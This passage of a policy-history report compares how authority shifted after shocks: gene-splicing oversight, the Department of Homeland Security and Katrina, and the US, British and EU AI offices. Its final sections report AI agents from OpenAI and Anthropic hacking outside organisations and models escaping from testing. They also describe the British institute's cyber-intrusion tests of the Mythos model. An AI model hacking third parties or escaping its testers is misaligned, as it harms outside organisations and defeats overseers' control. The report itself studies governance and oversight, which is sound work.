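Critics objected that the NIH could not both sponsor research and police it. Berger (1978), in *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge*, pointed out that Congress had just broken up the Atomic Energy Commission because it combined these roles. Berger worked for New York's attorney general, whose office wanted state rules, but he was right that the NIH lacked the capacity for widespread inspections.

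Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. He destroyed the bacteria that March after his department chair had spoken to the NIH's deputy director. The public learned of the breach only in September, from a reporter at *Science*. Cook-Deegan found that the breach posed no real danger and began as an honest mistake, but he also quotes the NIH office in charge describing itself as "desperately understaffed".

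### Rival claims in Cambridge and Congress

Opponents of the research looked for other venues. In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its newspaper notice for a public meeting about the laboratory did not mention recombinant DNA. Worried scientists invited a city councillor to observe the university's own review. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of Harvard, then called hearings.

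Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to make gene splicing a question of urban public health. He talked about sewers and crowded streets. Massachusetts cities already had broad powers to act against threats to health, so this framing gave the city a legal basis to intervene. The council paused the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers and neighbourhood organisers. The board favoured letting the work continue under the NIH guidelines with some additions, and an ordinance of February 1977 followed its advice. The ordinance prohibited P4 research and created a city biohazards committee. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and another signatory of the 1974 letter, complained that Cambridge now forbade work the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now,"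 he wrote.

Senator Edward Kennedy said that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. In 1976 the Senate passed his bill for a commission on biomedical research, but it died in the House. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 separate bills on recombinant DNA between mid-1976 and the end of 1978. Kennedy's main bill, S. 1217, would have created a national commission with non-scientist members to license everyone who used the technique, including companies. House members preferred H.R. 11192, introduced in 1978. Both bills cleared committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

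Even the NIH wanted some legislation. Fredrickson's staff drafted an early bill, mainly to override local rules. The bills failed anyway, for several reasons that are hard to rank:

- The evidence changed. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, and by October Berg had revised his own view of the risk.
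- Scientists lobbied hard. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, a press report of the time, noted the irony that some of those who had first sounded the alarm were now fighting the strictest proposals.
- Members of Congress disagreed. Some wanted strong rules with penalties, while others trusted scientists to regulate themselves or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the failure to these divisions.

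The guidelines probably also helped prevent legislation. They already covered most of the research, so members of Congress could let a bill die without leaving the field unregulated. Like the earthquake specialists in Birkland's work, the biologists were organised and had a plan ready, while their critics were divided over whether to seek a ban, licensing or seats on the committee.

### Companies

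The guidelines bound only those who took federal money. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that most companies had chosen to comply. According to the National Library of Medicine, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. Johnson's account is more convincing, since a 1980 Senate bill that would only have required such laboratories to report their work did not pass.

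The gap soon widened, because commercial uses came to account for at least 95 per cent of all recombinant DNA work, by Scheffler's figures. Cities filled part of the gap. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, chose Cambridge in 1980 despite its stricter rules, because its managers reasoned that the city had already fought over the issue, while neighbouring towns might still ban the company. They helped the city revise its ordinance to cover large-scale production, and the council passed it in 1981 with only Vellucci voting no. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, abandoned a site in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, after 200 anxious residents turned up to discuss it. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had their own regulations.

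### Open fields and the 1986 framework

The deliberate release of modified organisms was harder to fit into a system built around containment. The 1976 guidelines prohibited it, but the NIH later allowed exceptions, and in 1983 it approved a University of California field test of bacteria altered to protect plants from frost. Opponents sued, and a federal judge stopped the test in 1984. An appeals court agreed that the NIH had not properly examined the environmental effects.

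In June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It held that agencies should judge a product by its characteristics and use rather than by the technique that made it, and that existing laws were broadly sufficient. The NIH kept its role in laboratory research, and three other agencies took on most of the remaining oversight.

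| Agency | Main responsibility | Existing legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Food, drugs and medical devices | Food and drug law |
| Department of Agriculture | Crops, plant pests and veterinary vaccines | Plant-pest and animal-vaccine laws |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Microbial pesticides and many other commercial microbes | Pesticide and toxic-substances laws |

Relying on existing laws was quick because it needed no vote in Congress, but officials had to fit new organisms into old categories. The EPA treated some new microbes as new chemicals. The Department of Agriculture regulated modified crops largely through its power over plant pests, which applied because developers commonly inserted DNA from organisms that infect plants. In 2011 it decided that a herbicide-resistant grass made without such DNA fell outside its rules. The agencies also struggled to coordinate. Fredrickson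 notes that by 1990 the EPA was refusing to attend the committee meant to bring them together.

### Lasting, but patched

The arrangement has lasted. The NIH loosened its guidelines repeatedly, and by July 1981 it had exempted most work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used. The committee published its proposals in advance and debated them in public, and from the end of 1978 it included more members who were not biologists, which suggests that the loosening was not a sign of decay. In 1982 it rejected a plan to make the guidelines voluntary. It also survived the NIH director's 1996 proposal to dismantle it. In 2019 the NIH renamed the committee and ended its review of individual gene-therapy trials, but kept the guidelines.

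The test of fit gives a mixed result. The committee adapted to gene therapy without a new law, but it had no comparable way to extend its authority over companies or commercial products. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad, in breach of the guidelines and of rules on human experiments. He lost several grants, and the committee went on to review proposed gene therapy trials, 149 of them by the end of 1996. On a strict reading the oversight was brittle, although other institutions filled the gaps before anything went badly wrong. The hazards also turned out to be small, so the case is weak evidence of how a funder with few staff would have coped with a dangerous organism.

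Some historians criticise Asilomar for what it left out. During the 1960s and early 1970s, scientists and philosophers had argued about whether people should redesign living things, including themselves. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the American and German debates, contrasts this argument with the later concern for public health and workplace safety. Scheffler cites Herbert Gottweis's argument that the Asilomar approach, which ranked and managed risks, allowed technical criticism while keeping molecular biologists at the centre of regulation. The activist group Science for the People had made a similar point in an open letter to the conference, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

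The narrow question of safety was easier to settle. Biologists could test whether a strain survived outside the laboratory, and they could agree on precautions in four days, which they could hardly have done for the ethics of altering human beings. Even the Cambridge residents' board put such "philosophical issues" outside its task. But the wider questions returned in June 1980, when the heads of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations wrote to President Carter that no government body was properly addressing them. When the NIH committee took up gene therapy a few years later, its guidance to researchers contained more than a hundred questions.

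## The September 11 attacks and the Department of Homeland Security

On 11 September 2001 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Less than fifteen months later, Congress had approved the Department of Homeland Security, the largest reorganisation of the federal government in half a century. Scholars have studied this reallocation of authority more closely than any other that followed a shock. But it followed an attack, whereas a capability shock may be only a demonstration. Nobody could dismiss the danger as a company's publicity, as sceptics could with Claude Mythos. Voters were paying attention, so politicians risked more by seeming idle, and they passed a statute, whereas Mythos led to an executive order. An attack also reveals an enemy, which gives officials a reason to design new institutions around it. The case therefore suggests a rough upper limit on how much authority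 a shock can move, and what happens when the next danger is different.

### From a White House office to a department

The idea of a homeland security agency was older than the attacks. In March 2001 the Hart-Rudman commission, which Congress had set up to study national security, recommended a new agency built around the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters.

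President George W. Bush at first chose a much smaller arrangement, recruiting Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania, in October 2001 to run a homeland security office inside the White House. According to a Wilson Center paper, the administration argued that Ridge could see the president several times a day and act without going through Congress. If he had to answer to Congress, the budget director said, "a committee of 535 people" would run the war on terrorism. Officials also worried that a large merger would be disruptive.

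Ridge soon found his office too weak and began to argue for merging the Border Patrol, the Customs Service and the immigration service. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, under Democratic control, had held its first hearing on reorganisation the day after the attacks, and in the spring of 2002 it proposed a department that would also include the Coast Guard and FEMA. *The Homeland Security Hash*, which Light wrote four years after the department opened, attributes the president's change of mind largely to the congressional elections due that November. In Light's account, the White House did not want Democrats to lead on the issue, so it decided to propose a larger reorganisation than theirs.

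Five White House aides designed the merger in secret, partly to keep the affected agencies from defending their territory. They considered adding the FBI, the National Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration. One aide chose which nuclear research laboratory to include by calling a friend to ask which might fit. One aide recalled that when they briefed congressional staff, the staff kept raising points the group had missed.

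Ridge released the plan on 6 June 2002. The same day, an FBI agent, Coleen Rowley, told a Senate committee that her superiors had blocked an investigation of a suspicious flight student less than a month before the attacks. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November, and the department opened in March 2003, combining 22 agencies. Light puts its workforce at 180,000, while other scholars put it at nearly a quarter of a million.

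The merger did little to fix the failure that Rowley had described. The new department gained wide jurisdiction over borders and transport, but the FBI and the Central Intelligence Agency stayed outside it. It depended on them for warnings of attacks because it had no authority to collect intelligence itself. Its designers also forgot to create a chief intelligence officer, a post that the department added only in 2005.

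### The argument of "Crisis Bureaucracy"

Electoral competition explains why Bush wanted a department, but it is less clear why he wanted one so much larger than any rival proposal. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, argue that the merger also served domestic aims unrelated to terrorism. Many of the merged agencies had existing legal duties, or *legacy mandates*, such as preventing oil spills or inspecting imported plants. The merger gave them new security work, but Bush had promised it would need no extra money, so they had to take staff and funds from their older duties. A president who disliked some of this regulation could therefore weaken it without asking Congress to repeal any laws.

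Cohen and colleagues base the claim on three findings. The administration pressed for the largest possible department even though some of its own aides had identified security risks in the merger. Legislators and agency employees understood at the time that the merger threatened the agencies' existing mandates. The White House was also willing to consider including bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Cohen and colleagues find hard to explain unless it wanted to affect those bodies' other work. They concede that how far the president and his advisers consciously planned this "must await the judgment of history".

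The best numbers are for the Coast Guard, the largest agency in the merger. In the two years before the attacks, it spent 62 per cent of its working hours on duties other than security. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007) presents evidence of what happened after the attacks.

| Coast Guard measure | Change | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Hours protecting marine life | Down 33% | Year to March 2003, against the level before the attacks |
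| Hours on marine safety | Down 43% | Same |
| Hours on environmental protection | Down 64% | Same |
| Yearly spending on environmental protection | From over $250 million to under $150 million | 2001 and 2005 |
| Safety and environmental rules per year | 3.8, then 2.6, then about 2 | 1995–2000, 2001–02 and 2003–06 |
| Such rules with large economic effects | About one a year, then none | Eight years before the merger and four years after |

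The steepest falls came before the merger could have caused them. The year to March 2003 ended just as the Coast Guard joined the department, so the drop in hours must be due to the attacks, after which Coast Guard crews had to escort ships and guard ports. The last row is better evidence that the merger had an effect. If major rules had kept appearing at random at the old rate of one a year, the chance of four years with none would be about 2 per cent. But the numbers are small, and the Coast Guard attributed one delay, in its oil-spill rules, to its heavy counter-terrorism workload, much of which it would have had in any department.

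Cuéllar also reports that, excluding emergency spending, the share of the department's resources spent on work other than homeland security fell from 40 per cent in 2003 to 10 per cent in 2006. Light, writing at about the same time, counts only 65 per cent of the budget as homeland security in the proper sense, which leaves 35 per cent for everything else. The size of the shift depends on what an analyst counts as security.

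Some details of the department's design support the charge of intent. The administration split other agencies, leaving much of the power over customs revenue with the Treasury, but it moved the entire Coast Guard into the department, including its environmental work. Ridge had first advised against including the Coast Guard, and a House committee had voted to keep it out. The department had special offices to oversee privacy and drug enforcement, but none for safety or the environment.

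However, Light's description of the five aides suggests improvisation more than a scheme, and the wish to outdo the Senate could by itself explain the department's size. The accounts also disagree about who insisted on no new money. Cohen and colleagues stress the president's pledge, while Light says Congress wanted it. Congress did defend the older missions in one respect. CNAS (2022), a Washington research institute, notes that the Coast Guard kept all its responsibilities when it joined the department, and that the new law listed all 11 of its missions, six of them unrelated to homeland security.

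The attacks pulled resources away from agencies' old missions, and merging the agencies into the Department of Homeland Security probably made the change harder to reverse. It is unclear from the evidence whether the White House wanted that result. Whatever the motive, agencies given new duties without new money have to take resources from something else. Executive Order 14409 also gives agencies new duties to carry out with their existing funding.

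### Hurricane Katrina

Before the merger, FEMA was independent and answered directly to the president. Inside the department, its director reported to a secretary whom voters and Congress would judge mainly on terrorism. The department also began to take work away from FEMA. The same FEMA staff had helped states prepare for disasters, respond to them and rebuild. In January 2004 Ridge, by then the secretary, moved many of the preparedness grants to an office with a background in law enforcement. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had warned him that this would cut FEMA's responders off from the local officials they were meant to support.

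The new emphasis reached local governments through the grants. According to ABC News' *FEMA Was Unprepared for Katrina Relief Effort, Insiders Say* (2005), 75 cents of every federal dollar for emergency preparedness went to anti-terrorism programmes. New Orleans asked unsuccessfully to use grant money for cheap flat-bottomed boats so that its police and firefighters could rescue people from floods. Federal officials answered such complaints by saying that cities could buy anything useful in both an attack and a natural disaster. Government auditors partly supported them, finding that of the 36 abilities the department wanted emergency crews to have, 30 applied to both kinds of emergency.

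Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands went without essentials for almost a week, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). About 500 of FEMA's roughly 2,500 positions were vacant, and eight of its ten regional directors were acting directors. Its national response teams, which once had 125 to 175 members each, were down to about 25. The team that went to New Orleans had never trained together.

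Some of FEMA's problems had causes other than the merger. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, a review called the agency "a patient in triage" and criticised its leadership. It recovered under James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager whom President Clinton appointed. Bush's appointees began to replace experienced managers in 2001, two years before the merger. Brown, who joined that February, had spent about ten years as a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association. Twelve studies since 1992 had found faults in the system of reservists who make up most of FEMA's workforce in a disaster. Many long-serving staff were also reaching retirement age.

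The merger's contribution to the failure is harder to measure. Brown said that the department had taken $77.9 million from FEMA over three years, which he put at 14.8 per cent of FEMA's discretionary budget. The department's chief financial officer admitted to $25 million and attributed other transfers to start-up costs and to functions that had moved elsewhere. FEMA's acting chief operating officer said that paying the department's charges left too little money to fill vacant jobs. FEMA's loss of the preparedness grants also had more than one cause. Bush had proposed to put all preparedness for terrorism under FEMA, but Congress divided the work in the 2002 law, and Ridge then widened the split. His successor, Michael Chertoff, announced in July 2005 that he would remove FEMA's remaining preparedness work. Light lists this among the causes of the failure, but the change did not take effect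 until October, after the storm.

The two congressional inquiries into Hurricane Katrina drew different conclusions. *A Failure of Initiative*, the House report, concluded in its chapter on FEMA's preparedness that losses of staff, training and functions had made a poor performance "all but inevitable". The Senate committee, in *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of its report, agreed that separating preparation from response was a mistake but found no evidence that FEMA's place in the department was itself a problem. The committee had proposed the department in 2002 under its earlier name, so it was partly judging its own work. But it offered a good comparison in the Coast Guard, which belonged to the same department and rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans.

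FEMA's record in 2004 also complicates the case against the merger. Four hurricanes hit Florida that year, and *Using Organizations*, a history of the agency, describes its response as reasonably good apart from charges that it mismanaged relief money. But the president of the state emergency managers' association told Congress in April 2005, four months before Katrina, that this success rested on older programmes and would not last. Most likely, the department weakened an agency that would have struggled with a storm as large as Katrina anyway. The priority given to terrorism led directly to the separation of functions and the diversion of money, but not to the poor leadership or the reservist problem.

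JURIST's *Senate inquiry recommends scrapping FEMA after Katrina disaster* (2006) reports a bipartisan proposal by senators to replace FEMA with a new authority, still inside the department, which critics called a bureaucratic reshuffle. Congress instead kept FEMA and reformed it through the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006. The act made FEMA a distinct entity within the department and had its head report directly to the secretary. It also returned most of the preparedness work to FEMA from 31 March 2007, four years after the department opened, restoring an arrangement that existed before the department was created.

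### A weak regime

The 2006 law repaired one agency but left the wider problem unsolved. Peter May, a political scientist at the University of Washington, and his colleagues concluded that homeland security remained a weak *policy regime*. A policy regime is the set of ideas, institutions and interests that holds together a government's work on a problem, and all three can remain weak even when a department exists. *Policy Regime Perspectives* (May and Jochim, 2012) applies the term to policy and governing more generally.

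Many employees of the Department of Homeland Security accepted that fighting terrorism was important but did not see it as their own unit's main job. The merged agencies also brought 22 personnel offices and 19 financial systems. Fire chiefs applauded Secretary Michael Chertoff's plan for a separate preparedness directorate, while state emergency managers opposed it.

Congress had merged the agencies but not its own committees. In 2006, by Light's count, department officials had to testify before 70 different congressional committees and subcommittees. In the 1950s, by contrast, a single joint committee dominated Congress's work on nuclear power. O'Hara, Murphy and colleagues (2015) argue in *Turf Wars* that such divided oversight makes the country less secure, lets power drift to the executive and takes up time that the department's leaders need. One benefit may have been that committees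 with an old interest in fisheries or shipping had reason to ask what had become of those duties. Cuéllar also looked to vigorous congressional oversight to protect the older missions.

Weak or not, the department has lasted. Its inflation-adjusted spending rose from $55.9 billion in 2003 to $115.3 billion in 2025, according to USAFacts. Belonging to it still carries risks for the smaller agencies. In 2026, a 76-day funding lapse strained the finances of every part of the department, according to The Maritime Executive's *Congress Approves DHS Bill, Ending Coast Guard's Desperate Cashflow Crunch* (2026). Congress ended the lapse with a bill that funded everything except the immigration agencies, whose work had become the department's most contentious part.

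### How the cyber branch became CISA

The 2006 law that rebuilt FEMA also helped shape the government's main civilian cyber agency. The law exempted certain offices from the transfer to FEMA, and in 2007 the department grouped those that protected infrastructure and computer networks into a National Protection and Programs Directorate. No single disaster prompted its creation. Over the next decade it became the organization that other civilian agencies, and many companies, turned to after a serious hack.

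On 16 November 2018 President Trump signed a law that turned the directorate into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The law raised the organisation's standing and added few powers. CISA could warn companies, share information and help them recover, but it could seldom compel them to do anything. Without another attack, the department had adapted to a danger that was marginal to the debates of 2002, though this took sixteen years from the original act. The agency's new standing did not protect it from the staff cuts that came before its role in AI testing.

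## ChatGPT and the new AI offices in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The United States created the Department of Homeland Security in response to one attack, whereas ChatGPT confronted many governments at once. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and by a widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users two months later. Within about fourteen months of the release, the United States, Britain and the European Union had each set up an office to examine the most capable AI models.

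This comes close to a *natural experiment*, in which events, rather than a researcher, expose comparable groups to different conditions. If the shock was the same, later differences between the offices may come from how each government built its own. But the comparison is loose. ChatGPT only roughly fits the definition of a capability shock, because it demonstrated little that was technically new. OpenAI already sold developers access to models of similar ability, and ChatGPT's main effect was that more people tried one. More pointed warnings followed in 2023, including the release of the stronger GPT-4 in March and a May statement in which researchers and company heads compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. By the end of that year, officials were reacting to all of these events.

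The governments also copied one another. The US Commerce Department announced its institute while the commerce secretary and the vice-president were visiting Britain for an AI summit, and planned from the start for it to work with the British institute. The EU had begun writing its AI law nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. Because most leading developers are American, the US government had direct power over them that the British government lacked.

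### An American institute inside a standards agency

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It dealt with "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could help novices make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automate serious hacking, or escape human control by deception. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, 270 days to write voluntary guidelines for developers on *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

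The order also directed the commerce secretary to require developers to report what they were training, how they protected it from theft and how it performed in red-team tests. Until the secretary set other criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Its legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, describes as a Cold War law for ensuring the nation's defence.

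The sections on guidelines and reporting do not mention an AI safety institute, which the US Department of Commerce announced separately later the same week. According to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute, part of NIST, would develop standards for safety and testing, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study emerging risks.

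The institute could not compel anyone because only Congress can create new legal powers over private companies, and it had not voted on the institute. The institute therefore had only the authority of NIST, which writes standards that companies adopt by choice and does not license or fine them. The reporting duty belonged to the commerce secretary. The institute also lacked the indirect leverage that the National Institutes of Health had over gene splicing in the 1970s, since AI developers did not depend on NIST for grants. It gained access to models through voluntary agreements.

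Trump cancelled the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The reporting duty ended with the cancelled order, and Commerce had not finished the permanent version it had proposed the previous September. The institute survived because it did not legally depend on the order. But no statute protected it, so Commerce could change its purpose with a press release.

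On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he accused earlier officials of using national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". His examples did not include loss of human control, which the 2023 executive order on AI had named. The centre also gained work that had little to do with safety, such as assessing rival countries' AI systems and opposing burdensome regulation abroad.

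MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name and said that lawmakers now had to supply resources and authority. The testing work did continue, but the list of risks shrank and has stayed shorter. In autumn 2026 the centre took the name CAISSI, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same duties in the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

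Congress gave the office $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. House members pointed out in a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that this was a small part of the $55 million NIST received for AI research and measurement. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the office would need at least $84 million a year to do the work Trump's AI plan assigns to it.

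### A British taskforce with money and freedom to hire

Britain at first decided against a new regulator. In a white paper of March 2023, the government asked existing regulators to apply a few shared principles to AI. The following month it gave £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, which was meant to build national capability as well as make AI safe. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, and the taskforce's emphasis moved towards testing for extreme risks. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

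The institute grew quickly, partly because it could pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Hogarth said the government had deliberately freed the institute from much of its own bureaucracy. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, some 90 of them technical, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

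Unlike the American order, the British institute survived a change of governing party with its work largely intact, as Labour kept it after winning the general election of July 2024. On 14 February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. Three days earlier the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The timing suggests that the US government's change of tone influenced the British government, though the latter gave its own reasons and the institute had always done security work.

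The legal position of Britain's AI Security Institute is as weak as CAISI's. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so a minister could close it without asking Parliament. Its funding is more secure. DSIT plans to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. Inflation will erode the value of those payments, but few new bodies know their budget so far ahead.

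### How Britain responded to Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave the institute early access to Mythos, according to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute could compare the results with those of its earlier tests. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

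The AI Security Institute also tested Mythos on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial plant. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

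These results were soon out of date. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute tested a newer version about a month after the launch. The newer version captured the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but they show that the model can sometimes capture the industrial network, which the institute had earlier found it could not do.

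The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury responded next, with a joint statement on 15 May 2026. They judged that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, and worked faster and at lower cost. In the FCA text, they told boards to understand the risk and told firms to fix software flaws faster, check the outside software they rely on and prepare to recover from attacks. A closing note explains that none of this introduces new expectations, and the regulators relied on existing operational resilience rules, which already require firms to withstand disruption.

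They also sought information. The day before, the FCA had reopened a channel for collecting examples of good and poor practice with AI, according to Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026). CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, at the request of the Bank of England's governor, to brief the international Financial Stability Board on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences.

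Britain responded to the Mythos shock with almost no transfer of authority. The AI Security Institute tested the model, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations, and financial regulators supervised banks, much as each had done before. This partly supports the idea that a government with a competent institution in place has less need to reallocate jurisdiction quickly. But British agencies also had less authority to compete for, because Anthropic is an American company and none of them could decide who received the model.

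### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission's draft law of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict conditions on high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly, because its maker cannot know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to screen applicants.

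EU member states had noticed the gap before ChatGPT. They adopted their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after the chatbot's release, but diplomats had negotiated the text for months. It would have extended some of the high-risk conditions to general-purpose systems and left the details for later. ChatGPT changed what politicians wanted to do about these systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the makers of foundation models themselves, regardless of how customers used the models.

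France, Germany and Italy nearly reversed this in November 2023, when they proposed that model makers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany worried about burdening their promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. In December, negotiators agreed on a compromise that set lighter duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold. In Kingdon's terms, ChatGPT opened a window in which advocates could add a new part to a bill that was already moving.

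All makers of general-purpose models must now document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these dangers. The codes of conduct became a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply.

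The Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024, and the AI Act came into force that August. The Act gave the Commission, acting through the office, sole authority over general-purpose models. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks this avoids a weakness of Europe's data protection law, which 27 countries' authorities enforce unevenly. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, goes through the powers article by article:

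- Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information from a model's maker.
- If these are insufficient, or if an independent scientific panel raises an alert, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code where necessary.
- Article 93 lets it require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the European market.
- Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

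Before demanding access or measures, the office may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, as it does in competition cases.

### What had taken effect by late 2026

Companies launching new models had to comply with the EU's rules from August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them for another year. The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) reports that supervision of models released before 2 August 2025 starts only in August 2027.

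Meanwhile the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the proposal to 19 November 2025 and the final adoption to 29 June 2026. The changes came into force on 27 July. They delayed the rules on high-risk uses but, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

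| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers, and most duties to label AI content |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Supervision of models released before August 2025 |
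| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Governments postponed the oldest part of the law, the scheme for high-risk uses that dates from 2021, while the part that ChatGPT influenced most started on time. One probable reason is that the high-risk rules depend on technical standards that were not ready, whereas model makers could already follow the Code of Practice.

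The amendments also widened the office's jurisdiction. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office alone now supervises AI systems that run on a model from the same provider, and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The office thus supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT, but a recruitment tool that another firm builds on OpenAI's model generally falls to a national authority. Member states limited this transfer of power. Stieffatre, in *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, describes a draft that reduced the office's freedoms but strengthened the basis for its investigations, and national authorities kept some exceptions.

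The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By 1 September, the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had hacked outside organisations during the summer. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an inquiry into both companies and doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing.

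### The three offices compared

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Departmental decision, inside NIST | Directorate of a ministry | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act |
| Money | $10 million a year from Congress | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year | €46.5 million at the start |
| Staff | Less than a third of Britain's | About 250 in August 2025 | More than 140 before August 2026, then 38 more |
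| Power to compel | None | None | Information, model access, withdrawal, fines |
| Change of remit | Narrower risks, plus foreign AI systems | Bias and free speech out, crime in | Wider, to cover some products built on models |

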